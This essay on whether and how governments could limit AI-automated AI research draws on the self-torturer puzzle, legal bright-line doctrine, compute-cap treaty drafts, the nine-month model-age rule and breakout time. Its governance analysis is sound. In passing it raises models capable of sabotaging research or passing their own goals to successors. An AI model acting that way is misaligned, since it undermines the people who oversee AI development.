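Small steps can lead to a bad result even when one person takes all of them, knows where they lead and has nobody to deceive. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes, and then the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there, or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn it back.

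Each week the man has a clear reason to advance and collect the money, because he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. But he can feel the difference between distant ones, and at setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

His preferences, with ≻ meaning "is preferred to", are:

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, … , 1,000 ≻ 999, but also 0 ≻ 1,000.

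The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that if you prefer C to B and B to A, you must prefer C to A. Applying this rule 999 times to the man's first thousand preferences gives 1,000 ≻ 0, which contradicts his last preference. His preferences form a circle, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. Yet each preference seems sensible, and Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

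A laboratory could be in this position too. Handing one more task to AI visibly saves time, while the loss of human control is too small to notice. The laboratory is worse off than Quinn's man in one way, because he can try setting 800 for a few minutes and learn exactly how much it hurts, but a laboratory can't briefly try nearly complete automation and be sure it can reverse it. Unlike him, though, the laboratory is allowed to go back a step by returning a task to people, although this may be slow and expensive.

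Quinn argued that the man should decide at the start where to stop, and then stop there. White (2015) reports in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that Quinn thought a reasonable plan continues to bind as long as the person who made it correctly anticipated all the facts. At setting 300, the man knows nothing important that he did not know at the start, so he has no reason to change his plan. AI companies will rarely be in that situation, because new models and safety results arrive every few months. A company that wants to go further can nearly always find a fact that it did not anticipate when it made its plan.

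White objects that the answer does not cover a man who never makes a plan. If he expects to stop in time and ends up at 1,000, he has broken no plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. White proposes that we judge his choices by the plans he could reasonably have made, whether or not he made any. This standard would be useful for judging companies, since a company could not excuse full automation by saying it had never promised to stop.

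### Stopping at a point that is not special

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that the man needs a plan. If he planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26, he has more money and feels no more pain, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Their own answer starts from what they call a vague project, such as writing a book. You have to work on many afternoons to finish a book, but no particular afternoon is necessary. If you ask each afternoon whether that day's work will determine if the book gets written, the answer is always no, and if you act on that answer every time, you will never write the book.

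A vague project therefore requires you to do enough over the whole period, without requiring anything at a particular moment. It also permits you to work on a given afternoon, even if you would rather read the newspaper and one more article would do no harm. The self-torturer has two such projects, which are to make a good amount of money and to live fairly free of pain. He must stop somewhere that satisfies both, and he may stop at 300 without showing that 300 is better than 301. If he goes on to 1,000, his conduct as a whole is irrational even though no single turn of the dial was irrational.

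Tenenbaum and Raffman add that the right choice about a step can depend on whether more steps will follow. They imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. He should accept, because no further injections will follow. The self-torturer may refuse an identical offer because he faces a long series of them. A company asking for 200 more hours will naturally present its request as a one-off, like Barry's injection. The regulator can refuse without claiming that those 200 hours are dangerous, provided it has good reason to expect more requests.

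Some philosophers reject the puzzle. They argue that if all 1,000 steps together do more harm than good, then the average step does too, so at least one step must do more harm than good. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a version of this argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. If the man described his pain many times at each setting, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. He would then have evidence that neighbouring settings differ, and at some point the extra pain would no longer be worth the money.

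Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. No cigarette is a worse choice than the one before, so the standard theory seems to allow only smoking every cigarette or none. They think a person can reasonably smoke a few and quit.

Automation might be risky in the same way. Suppose each of the 300 steps on the automation scale carried an independent 0.5% chance of a serious accident. A company might accept that chance once, but all 300 steps together would carry a 78% chance of at least one accident.

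Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, is not convinced that any of this requires a new theory of rational choice. He argues that vague projects give no reason to revise the theory if they merely produce sorites arguments, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show otherwise, even for the self-torturer. But hardly anyone doubts that the man should stop before 1,000, and the dispute is about why he should.

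### When rivals also take the next step

Tenenbaum and Raffman assume that the self-torturer "fully controls the outcome", but a laboratory with competitors does not. It can stop automating its own research, but its rivals may carry on, and it will then bear some of the danger without getting any of the benefit.

Take two laboratories that are each deciding whether to automate one more task. Suppose that getting ahead of the other is worth 3 points, falling behind costs 3, and every step that either one takes adds a danger that costs both of them 2. The first laboratory's results are then:

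| | Rival holds still | Rival takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory holds still | 0 | −5 |
| Laboratory takes the step | 1 | −4 |

Whatever the rival does, the laboratory gains 1 point by taking the step. The same is true for the rival, so both take it and end up at −4, although both would have preferred to stay at 0. Unlike the self-torturer, these laboratories cannot escape their problem by making up their minds, because each has already chosen sensibly, given what the other may do.

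The disadvantage of refusing also grows with time. If each step makes research 2% faster, a laboratory that stops will face a rival that is 22% faster after ten more steps and 2.7 times as fast after fifty. The laboratory may have had two vague projects, to keep people in control of its research and to remain among the leaders, and at some point it can no longer do both. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, it must then revise at least one of them, but instrumental reasoning alone may not determine which. Commercial pressure will often determine which project the laboratory revises.

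Competition is therefore a strong reason to doubt limits that companies set for themselves, but it is also a reason to want a limit that binds all of them. In the example above, if every violation were penalized, a penalty of more than 1 point would make holding still the better choice for both laboratories. If the regulator caught only one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points. As the gains from going further grow, the penalty or the chance of being caught has to grow too.

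### Whether the steps go unanswered

Small steps can defeat an enforced limit only if the enforcer does not respond to them, and their size does not guarantee that. Workers who handle radioactive material wear badges that add up the small doses they receive. When the total reaches the limit, the employer can move the worker to other duties, even though the last dose was no larger than the ones before it. A regulator can treat research steps the same way if it can see them, adds them up and is willing to act when the total is too high.

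Splitting a project evades a limit only if the regulator looks at each part separately, and redescribing it works only if the regulator accepts the company's labels. Small revisions can double a limit only if nobody with the power to object compares the new limit with the original. A company that stops just short of the limit, however, has obeyed the law. If 9,900 hours is too dangerous, lawmakers need a lower limit or a better proxy.

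Whether anyone responds to small steps is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between fields. Schelling believed that the Soviet Union had increased its presence in Cuba step by step for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience was limited. In October 1962 the United States responded with a naval blockade. He also thought that the Korean War may have begun as a small move that its planners wrongly hoped would stay below the American threshold for a response.

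The relevant evidence for limits on AI research includes how firms behave just below legal thresholds, how courts treat activities that firms have split up, and how companies have revised their own safety limits. Competition may also help the regulator, since a laboratory that obeys the limit has good reason to report a rival that does not. Much also depends on whether the regulator can follow a model across projects, because an inspector who reads only the file on one 8,000-hour project will find nothing wrong, even though the model's five projects total 40,000 hours.

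## The reply that law draws arbitrary lines and enforces them

Supporters of a limit on AI research can point out that ordinary law is full of arbitrary numbers. Legislators choose the ages, speeds, distances and sums of money at which duties begin, and they can rarely explain why each number is not slightly higher or lower. Courts still enforce these numbers, and most people obey them. Supporters can argue that if a driving age of 16 is acceptable, an equally arbitrary limit on automated research should be too.

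### A tax on five-year loans

The best-known statement of this argument comes from a dissent in Louisville Gas v. Coleman, a 1928 U.S. Supreme Court case about a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages. The tax was 20 cents per $100 on loans of five years or more, and shorter loans were exempt. A $100,000 loan was therefore taxed $200 if it ran for 60 months and nothing if it ran for 59. A gas company argued that this difference violated its constitutional right to equal treatment.

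Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would have upheld the tax. He wrote that the law has to distinguish night from day and childhood from maturity, so somebody has to fix the point where one becomes the other. The point seems arbitrary when considered apart from that need, since it could nearly as well be a little to one side. But neither mathematics nor logic can place it exactly, so Holmes concluded that courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

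In a separate dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis listed similar lines that the Court had already upheld. One state's fire inspection law applied to hotels with 50 rooms but not 49, and another state inspected mines with six workers but not five. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, someone who inherited $10,000 kept $9,700, while someone who inherited $10,001 was taxed at a higher rate and kept only $9,600.96.

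The other five justices struck the Kentucky tax down. They accepted that a state could charge more for recording a longer loan, but they objected to using the length of the loan to decide who paid the tax at all, since both kinds of lender received the same legal protection. That objection would have been just as strong if Kentucky had drawn the line at 48 months or 72, because it was to using loan length as a proxy, whatever the cutoff. Holmes defended the proxy because he thought long loans were typically large deals financed by bonds that easily escaped other taxes, while short ones typically went to needy people who mortgaged their homes.

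The case therefore supports only the conclusion that, when a line is needed, lawmakers do not have to justify the exact number. They still have to show that what they measure is related to what they care about. A law that limited AI research by the number of people a company employs, for example, would be indefensible wherever it set the limit.

### The range in which a line can lie

In Roper v. Simmons, which ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) reasoned much as Holmes had. The majority admitted that the qualities of youth do not disappear at 18, and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. But "a line must be drawn", it wrote, and it chose 18 because society already treats that age as the start of adulthood for many purposes. In 1988 four justices had drawn the line at 16. One could reasonably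 defend either age, but not 9 or 35.

Having a line can matter far more than exactly where it lies. Suppose that having no limit on automated research would do 100 units of harm, while a limit anywhere between steps 200 and 240 of the 300-step automation scale would do 10 to 15, counting both the remaining danger and the useful research lost. Choosing the worst place in that range instead of the best would add 5 units of harm, while setting no limit would add at least 85. A critic who shows that step 220 is no better than step 221 has found a real flaw, but it accounts for only a small part of those 5 units.

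Segerie's remark that he did not care whether someone added or removed a zero makes sense only if the range of reasonable limits is wide and the harm is nearly the same throughout it. If the total harm varied from 10 to 90 depending on where lawmakers put the limit, where they put it would matter almost as much as whether they set one. Holmes could take the reasonable range for granted because everyone knows roughly when night falls, but for AI research, people would first have to agree on the range.

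### Comparing the errors of a rule with the errors of a judge

Even a well-placed line will give the wrong result in some cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains these errors by comparing a rule with its purpose. A minimum driving age is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it also stops responsible 15-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless 40-year-olds drive. Schauer does not consider such a rule defective, as DeCew notes in a review of his book *Playing by the Rules*, but the bad cases do raise the question of whether to revise it. Meanwhile, officials have to apply the rule even in those cases. An official who ignores it whenever it seems not to serve its purpose is treating it only as a rule of thumb.

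The obvious alternative is for someone to judge each case on its merits. Schauer replies that we should compare the rule's errors with the errors that real officials would make without it, and not with perfect decisions. For example, suppose companies propose 1,000 research projects, 200 of them dangerous. The 10,000-hour limit on AI agents stops 170 of the dangerous projects and misses 30, and it also blocks 70 safe ones. Instead of using this rule, the government could ask a panel of experts to judge each project. If blocking a safe project does 1 unit of harm and allowing a dangerous one does 10, the results might be:

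| Who decides | Dangerous projects allowed | Safe projects blocked | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000-hour rule | 30 | 70 | 100 | 370 |
| A panel that errs at random in 15% of cases | 30 | 120 | 150 | 420 |
| A panel that errs at random in 10% of cases | 20 | 80 | 100 | 280 |
| A panel that companies can sway | 50 | 40 | 90 | 540 |

The crude rule does less harm than the random panel if the panel is wrong 15% of the time. If the panel is wrong 10% of the time, it makes as many errors as the rule but fewer of the more harmful kind, so it does less harm. The two do equal harm when the panel is wrong about 13% of the time.

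But real panels seldom err at random. A company knows more about its own project than the panel does, and will present it in the best light. In the last row, this leads the panel to allow a quarter of the dangerous projects and block only 5% of the safe ones. That panel makes fewer errors than the rule but does much more harm.

The majority in Roper worried about a similar bias. Missouri wanted to let jurors consider each young offender's maturity, but the justices feared that the brutality of a crime would outweigh any evidence that the offender was immature. They also doubted that anyone could judge maturity reliably. Professional rules forbid psychiatrists from diagnosing antisocial personality disorder in patients under 18, so the justices thought it wrong to ask jurors for an even graver judgement.

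Schauer does not think this comparison always favors rules, and he has some sympathy for people who believe we overestimate how often officials err. But he also values rules because they settle who has the power to decide. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of 30 for senators. Even if 35 would now serve the original purpose better, Congress may not apply 35, because the Constitution does not give it the power to revise that rule. A laboratory might likewise be right that its 12,000-hour project is safe. Under a fixed limit, it would still have to persuade the people who can change the law before going ahead.

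### The cost of precision

Much of the economics of this choice comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before people act. They leave the content of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", for a court to decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to study the subject in advance, but less work to use, because people and courts don't have to work out what it requires in each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often.

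Suppose a rule costs $10 million to research and write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to research and write and $100,000 to apply to each case. The rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $99,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper overall at the 91st case. Speeding might produce that many cases in a morning. Whether AI research is also frequent conduct depends on what the law counts as a case. If regulators reviewed ten AI companies four times a year, reaching 91 cases would take more than two years, and the rule might be out of date by then. If the law instead applied to each research project, and each company ran 1,000 projects a year, the rule would pay for itself within a week.

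Rules also guide people before they act. It is usually easier to find out what a rule requires than to predict a court's judgement, so people are more likely to behave as lawmakers intended. This matters more when the harm is hard to undo. If a court rules in 2029 that a company's level of automation was unreasonable in 2027, it can fine the company, but it cannot reverse the loss of control that the law was meant to prevent.

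Kaplow also points out that a rule can be subtler than a standard, contrary to common belief. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule with different limits for different kinds of research, and a busy official can apply a standard by looking at one or two facts. Much of the error in the 10,000-hour rule comes from its simplicity, and lawmakers could reduce that error by putting more work into writing the rule.

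The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, by contrast, argues in *The Value of Vagueness* that vague law is sometimes better than precise law. He argues that precision can itself be arbitrary, and that on some subjects it is impossible. A law against leaving a child under 12 alone for more than 30 minutes, for example, would make criminals of careful parents with sensible 11-year-olds and miss neglectful parents who never leave the house. A vague duty not to neglect a child fits the purpose much better. Endicott adds that vague standards can leave decisions to people who are well placed to make them, and can encourage people to organise their affairs in ways that serve the law's purpose.

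AI research may be a subject of this kind. A law could require a company to keep enough people who understand its research that they could stop it and undo the results. The company knows far better than a legislator how many people that takes, and it could not satisfy the law by counting hours. *Comprehension Audits*, by Bodkin and colleagues, similarly calls for human understanding.

But the company would also be the first to interpret its duty. *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* argues that words like "reasonable" and "excessive" may respect people's intelligence more than precise rules do, because people have to think about how to apply them. But it may be hard to get people to apply such words to themselves the way officials later will. An AI company in a close race has a strong incentive to interpret "enough people" in its own favor, and so do its rivals.

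Legislators can combine a fixed limit with a vaguer standard. Drivers must obey the speed limit and must also drive carefully, so someone who drives at 50 in thick fog can break the law without exceeding the limit. A legislature could similarly set a fixed ceiling on automation and add a vague duty of human oversight below it. The ceiling would still bind a company that had convinced itself the duty required little.

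### Why an arbitrary point can hold

Some arbitrary limits last, even though lawmakers could have chosen a different number and may seem likely to change it soon. Schelling, whose account of salami tactics explains how opponents erode a commitment, also explained why some arbitrary points last. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Economists call such an answer a focal point, or Schelling point. Each person has reason to choose noon because they expect the other to choose it.

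A focal point alone will not restrain a company that gains by automating its research, because the company is not trying to coordinate with anyone. Those who would have to respond, such as regulators, legislators and foreign governments, need a focal point because each will be more willing to act if it expects the others to act at the same point.

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) gives an example of what happens without such an agreement. In an imaginary country, 49% of people are atheists who want to ban religion, and the rest are split evenly among 51 religions. The government proposes to ban the Taoists. The Zoroastrians dislike Taoists, so they go along with it, and they also go along with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. The atheists now outnumber the remaining believers by 49 to 48 and can ban whomever they like. The religions should have agreed at the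 start to defend every one of them, including those they disliked. The 51 groups could easily agree on "no bans at all", but they would have to negotiate endlessly over a list of acceptable exceptions.

Alexander also applies the idea to one person's decisions over time. In his example, he is playing a computer game in the evening and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and another ten seem just as harmless at 12:10. If he compares stopping at midnight with stopping at 12:10, he will keep playing. But if he set midnight as his limit earlier in the evening, he can compare stopping now with giving up the only limit he is likely to respect, and probably playing until morning. A regulator asked for 200 extra hours can likewise compare keeping the present limit with having no credible limit at all.

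Another of his examples suggests why somebody should choose the limit early. Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He would happily take five and stop, but after five he cares slightly less about non-violence and is happy to take five more, and so on until he is a murderer. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, whose preferences stay the same, Gandhi wants something different after each step. A company's preferences may change too, if the researchers who valued human control leave as AI takes over their work. A limit set by the company's present staff, and enforced by someone outside it, would not depend on what their successors want.

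These examples partly answer the critic in the LessWrong exchange who saw no Schelling threshold for AI. The naturally obvious points on the automation scale are its two ends, and neither would make a useful limit, but law and habit can make another point obvious. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without most people worrying that other opinions will be banned next. The majority in Roper could rely on 18 because so many earlier laws had used it.

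A new limit on AI research would have no such history, so its supporters would have to make it credible in other ways. They could publish it well before any company reached it and commit to specific penalties. It is much harder to rally people around a point that companies have already passed, just as Alexander finds 12:10 a less natural bedtime than midnight.

### How far AI research resembles driving

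Ages and speeds are unusually easy to regulate, because a police officer can read a driver's age from a licence and measure a car's speed in a second. Anthropic's figure of 26%, by contrast, depended on its own model grading records the company held.

A defender of the limit could answer that income tax is a better comparison than a driving age. Taxable income is a complicated figure that taxpayers calculate from their own records, but governments can still base large penalties on it because they have detailed accounting rules, auditors, and reports from employers and banks. Regulators of AI research have hardly any of this yet. Governments can therefore enforce a line on something hard to measure, but they need an expensive system to do it, and somebody would first have to build one for AI research.

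A more serious difference is that people cannot change their age to suit the law. A 17-year-old who wants to vote has to wait, whereas a Kentucky lender could avoid the mortgage tax by writing a loan for 59 months. AI companies are much more like the lender, and their technology also changes even when they aren't trying to avoid a limit. Suppose that, a year after the 10,000-hour law takes effect, better agents can do the same work in fewer hours. Of 200 dangerous projects, only 90 now exceed the limit, along with 30 safe ones. Although nobody has broken or amended the law, the harm done under it rises from 370 units to 1,130, about twice as much as under the panel that companies could sway.

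Schauer mentions a real case of this kind. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases over anything worth more than $20, which was worth far more in 1791 than it is now. The threshold has not changed in over two centuries, but it no longer excludes the small disputes it once did.

Lawmakers can revise a number to keep up with the technology, as Segerie wants a technical body to do. But this weakens the other half of the defence, because a number that changes every year is a poor focal point. Companies will lobby over each revision, and people will stop expecting the current figure to last. One compromise is to fix the formula for revising the number, as governments do when they index tax brackets to inflation. The limit on hours could then fall automatically as agents became more productive. People could expect the formula to last, although someone would still have to measure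 the agents' productivity.

The size of a single error may matter most. A bad 16-year-old driver can kill several people, but a country can observe thousands of young drivers and raise the driving age if too many crash. Holmes also relied on large numbers when he wrote that an occasional exception does not make a law bad if it is right for "the run of cases". With about ten leading AI companies, there are few cases to learn from. If supporters of a ban are right about the danger, a single exception could also do more harm than all the correct decisions prevent.

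High stakes are a better argument for a stricter line than for no line, though a critic might conclude that they make a crude line too unreliable. The stakes are also high if a panel makes the decision. Suppose a limit of 4,000 hours would stop 195 of the 200 dangerous projects in the original example but also block 400 of the 800 safe ones. If blocking a safe project does 1 unit of harm and allowing a dangerous one does 10, this limit results in 450 units of harm, compared with 370 for the 10,000-hour limit. If allowing a dangerous project does 1,000 units of harm, the 4,000-hour limit results in 5,400 units, compared with 30,070 for the 10,000-hour limit and 20,080 for the panel that errs in 10% of cases.

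The justices in Roper made a similar choice. They accepted a rule that would sometimes spare a mature offender because they considered it worse to execute an immature one. But the mature offender still faced life in prison. Giving up half of all safe research is a much greater sacrifice, particularly if some of it would have led to new medicines, and people who doubt the danger will not agree to it.

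## The proposal to set the limit early, on something that can be counted

Several groups have tried to write limits that avoid the word "self-improvement". They would regulate something that can be counted, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the age of the model that helps with research, and set the limit well short of the point where they expect danger. If a company has to stop long before its research becomes dangerous, it matters much less that nobody can say exactly when assistance turns into self-improvement.

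### A cap on training runs

The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It counts the arithmetic operations in each training run:

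| Operations in the run | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Nobody may carry out the run |

For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would also have to keep the chips in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small unregistered cluster could avoid the monitoring but would struggle to reach the banned range. Inspectors would count the chips, measure their power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see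 whether the results match.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a low limit on training operations because nobody knows where the danger begins. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the proposed limit. People could keep using those models but could not build new ones of that size. Other drafters have chosen very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals with specific thresholds, with bans starting at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations.

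A cap of this kind forbids large models that would have been harmless, although the draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. It also permits things that supporters of a ban on self-improvement want to stop. Under the cap alone, a laboratory could let AI run every project as long as its training runs stayed small, because the cap limits the number of operations regardless of whether people or AI do the research.

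The draft treaty also lets people keep running existing models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable of bringing superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed today would probably need those more invasive controls.

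### How the continuum returns in the research ban

A cap on operations weakens as researchers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. To keep the same control over what people can build, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

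Chip limits would leave much of this research possible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements in training methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimates the hardware used to develop each one. Even a limit of 8 H100s, half the treaty's figure, could have allowed half of these improvements.

The draft therefore also restricts research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes research on training methods that would "significantly" increase the abilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically" reduce the computing power they need. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, unless that research advances general abilities.

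This definition avoids the original continuum objection because it applies however much of the work AI does. A person who discovers a forbidden training method without AI breaks the rule just as an AI agent would. But the words "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" create a new continuum, between trivial improvements and forbidden ones. A technique that saves 2% of the computing power is hardly dramatic, but 35 such techniques combined would cut the requirement by about half.

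Scher and colleagues leave this boundary to a technical body, which would sort restricted research into work that governments monitor and work they ban. Its director could move the boundary immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is much like what Segerie wanted.

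The draft also contains a real bright line. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, so an inspector would check whether a technique is on the list, not how much it improves the model. A harmless new technique would be illegal at that scale until officials added it. Someone would still have to judge which techniques belong on the list, but only once for each technique, before anyone used it.

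*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the treaty's drafters, describes 28 ways to check or support a research ban but leaves open what the ban should cover. Inspectors could work full-time inside laboratories, AI could search a company's code for new training algorithms, and governments could reward whistleblowers. Companies could also be required to register their research plans in advance. If forbidden research then took place, either the authority had misjudged a registered plan or the company had evaded registration, and evasion would be much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

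These methods work best at known companies. Scher considers a cluster of about 8 H100s effectively undetectable, and expects secret data centres to be the hardest problem. That problem gets worse as AI improves, because a secret project today needs both chips and rare experts, but would need only chips if AI could do the research. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people. Both figures are guesses, and the few people who continued could matter a great deal if one of them made an advance as important as the transformer.

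### The ban on "found systems" improving AI

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, addresses self-improvement more directly by making it one of its conditions for safety that no AI may improve another AI. To exclude ordinary software, such as a spelling checker that a programmer writes line by line, the plan applies the ban only to "found systems", which a computer finds through mathematical optimisation. A language model is a found system because a training process finds the billions of numbers inside it.

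An inspector could usually tell which kind of system a company was using, because that depends on how the system was built, not on how clever it is. It would be harder to find out what the company used it for. If an engineer asks a chatbot to explain an error message and then fixes a training run, the inspector has to decide whether the chatbot improved an AI.

After the plan appeared, a reader on an online forum objected that this condition would be too unpopular to adopt and that a weaker version would not be useful. The reader also thought it added little protection that the rest of the plan didn't already provide. A co-author replied that the ban would affect only a very small subset of AI activities and leave most harmless software alone. The reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found systems.

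The rule would be clear, but the reader was right about its drawback. It would forbid help that almost nobody considers dangerous. The definition exempts hand-written programs, which make up most of the world's software, but it covers practically every system that an AI researcher would now call AI assistance. On the scale of 300 steps, it puts the line near the first step. Read strictly, the ban would outlaw even code completion whenever the completed code helped to train a model, which would turn the conclusion of the downward sorites argument into law.

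ControlAI's later plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, uses narrower wording. It calls for a ban on "automated AI research" as one of several abilities that could lead to superintelligence. This wording could exempt the engineer with the error message, but it again raises the question of how much automation is too much.

### Rules about which model may help

A law could instead allow any amount of AI assistance but restrict which models provide it. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The paper, published after employees of the leading companies had called for tools to slow automated research, also proposes minimum shares of computing power for other uses and a cap on risk.

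An auditor can check a model's age from the company's training records. The rule also slows the loop in which each model helps build the next, because a new model must wait nine months before it can help. A company that might otherwise complete six rounds in eighteen months, at one every three months, could complete two at most.

The AI Futures Project gives three reasons to like this rule. It delays the arrival of models capable enough to sabotage research or pass their own goals to their successors. The public would probably get to use new models before companies could use them for research, which would give society more time to respond. And the rule has more effect when progress is faster. If models become 20% more useful each year, a nine-month-old model is only about 13% less useful than the newest one. If they become twice as useful every month, the newest is 512 times as useful. People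 who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

But the auditor must also decide whether a model's work counts as conducting or assisting AI research. For example, a new model might write a data-processing tool for a company's sales team, and the engineers who train models might then adopt it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such decisions with practice. It would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. Without the exemptions, researchers could not use the newest model to look for dangerous faults in its successor.

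The nine-month rule replaces the boundary between assistance and self-improvement with one between AI research and other work. It forbids the newest model from fixing a typo in a training script but lets a nine-month-old model run the whole laboratory. Whether that is safe depends on how capable the older model is. A fixed cap on the capability of models used for research would address this. The group mentions such a cap as an alternative, but thinks the United States could adopt one unilaterally only if it were fairly high.

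Foreign competition also limits the nine-month rule. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies obeyed the rule, they would at first be doing research with weaker models than their Chinese rivals. The group still favours a domestic rule, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow down as well.

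In a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested an even simpler rule. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. He argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should first stop using that model itself.

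Under this rule, someone would only have to keep a ranking and find out what the leading laboratory used its best model for. The frontier could still advance, although Howard wrote that it would "by definition" stop. Suppose one laboratory's model scores 100 and its rival's scores 95. The rival could use the first laboratory's model to build one that scores 105. The first laboratory would then be free to use the rival's model to reach 110. The rule would reduce the leader's advantage, but the frontier could keep moving as long as the laboratories took turns in the lead. A laboratory could also keep its best model out of the ranking by keeping it secret.

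### Breakout time

None of these rules gives a reason to set the limit at one number rather than another. One method, used in arms control, is to start with the danger and work backwards. Breakout time is the time a country would need to build a nuclear weapon if it stopped obeying an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at one year or more, so that other countries could notice and respond. For AI, breakout time would be the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted systems to dangerous ones.

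This gives lawmakers a reason to ban systems that are not dangerous themselves. It also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Suppose danger begins at 100 on some scale of ability, and the speed of progress rises with the square of the level already reached. If a team needs 12 months to get from 80 to 100, it needs 20 months to get from 60 to 80. A limit could be set at 80 to guarantee one year of warning, but it would have to be set at 67 to guarantee two years and at 57 to guarantee three.

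In September 2026, an advocate of this method argued for setting the limit two to three years short of full self-improvement, even though one year might be enough for governments to respond. Any estimate could be badly wrong, and expecting three years and getting one is much safer than expecting one and getting four months. The advocate thought full self-improvement was only one or two years away at the current pace, so the limit would have to be below the best existing models, and companies would have to destroy some of them.

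Destroying those models might not be enough, because anyone can keep a copy of a published model. The advocate put the best published models six to eight months behind the leading private ones. By those estimates, a team starting from a published model would need between 18 and 32 months at the current pace, which may be less than the two-year minimum. Governments would have to make up any shortfall by restricting chips. Scher and colleagues believe shutting down all existing AI chips and the factories that make them could extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep monitored chips in use because of their benefits.

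Nobody can count breakout time directly. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and physicists could use those figures to calculate how quickly Iran could produce enough material for a bomb. AI has no comparable formula, so lawmakers would still need a countable limit on chips, operations or models. Breakout time can help them choose that limit, but how much it helps depends on how accurately forecasters can estimate it.

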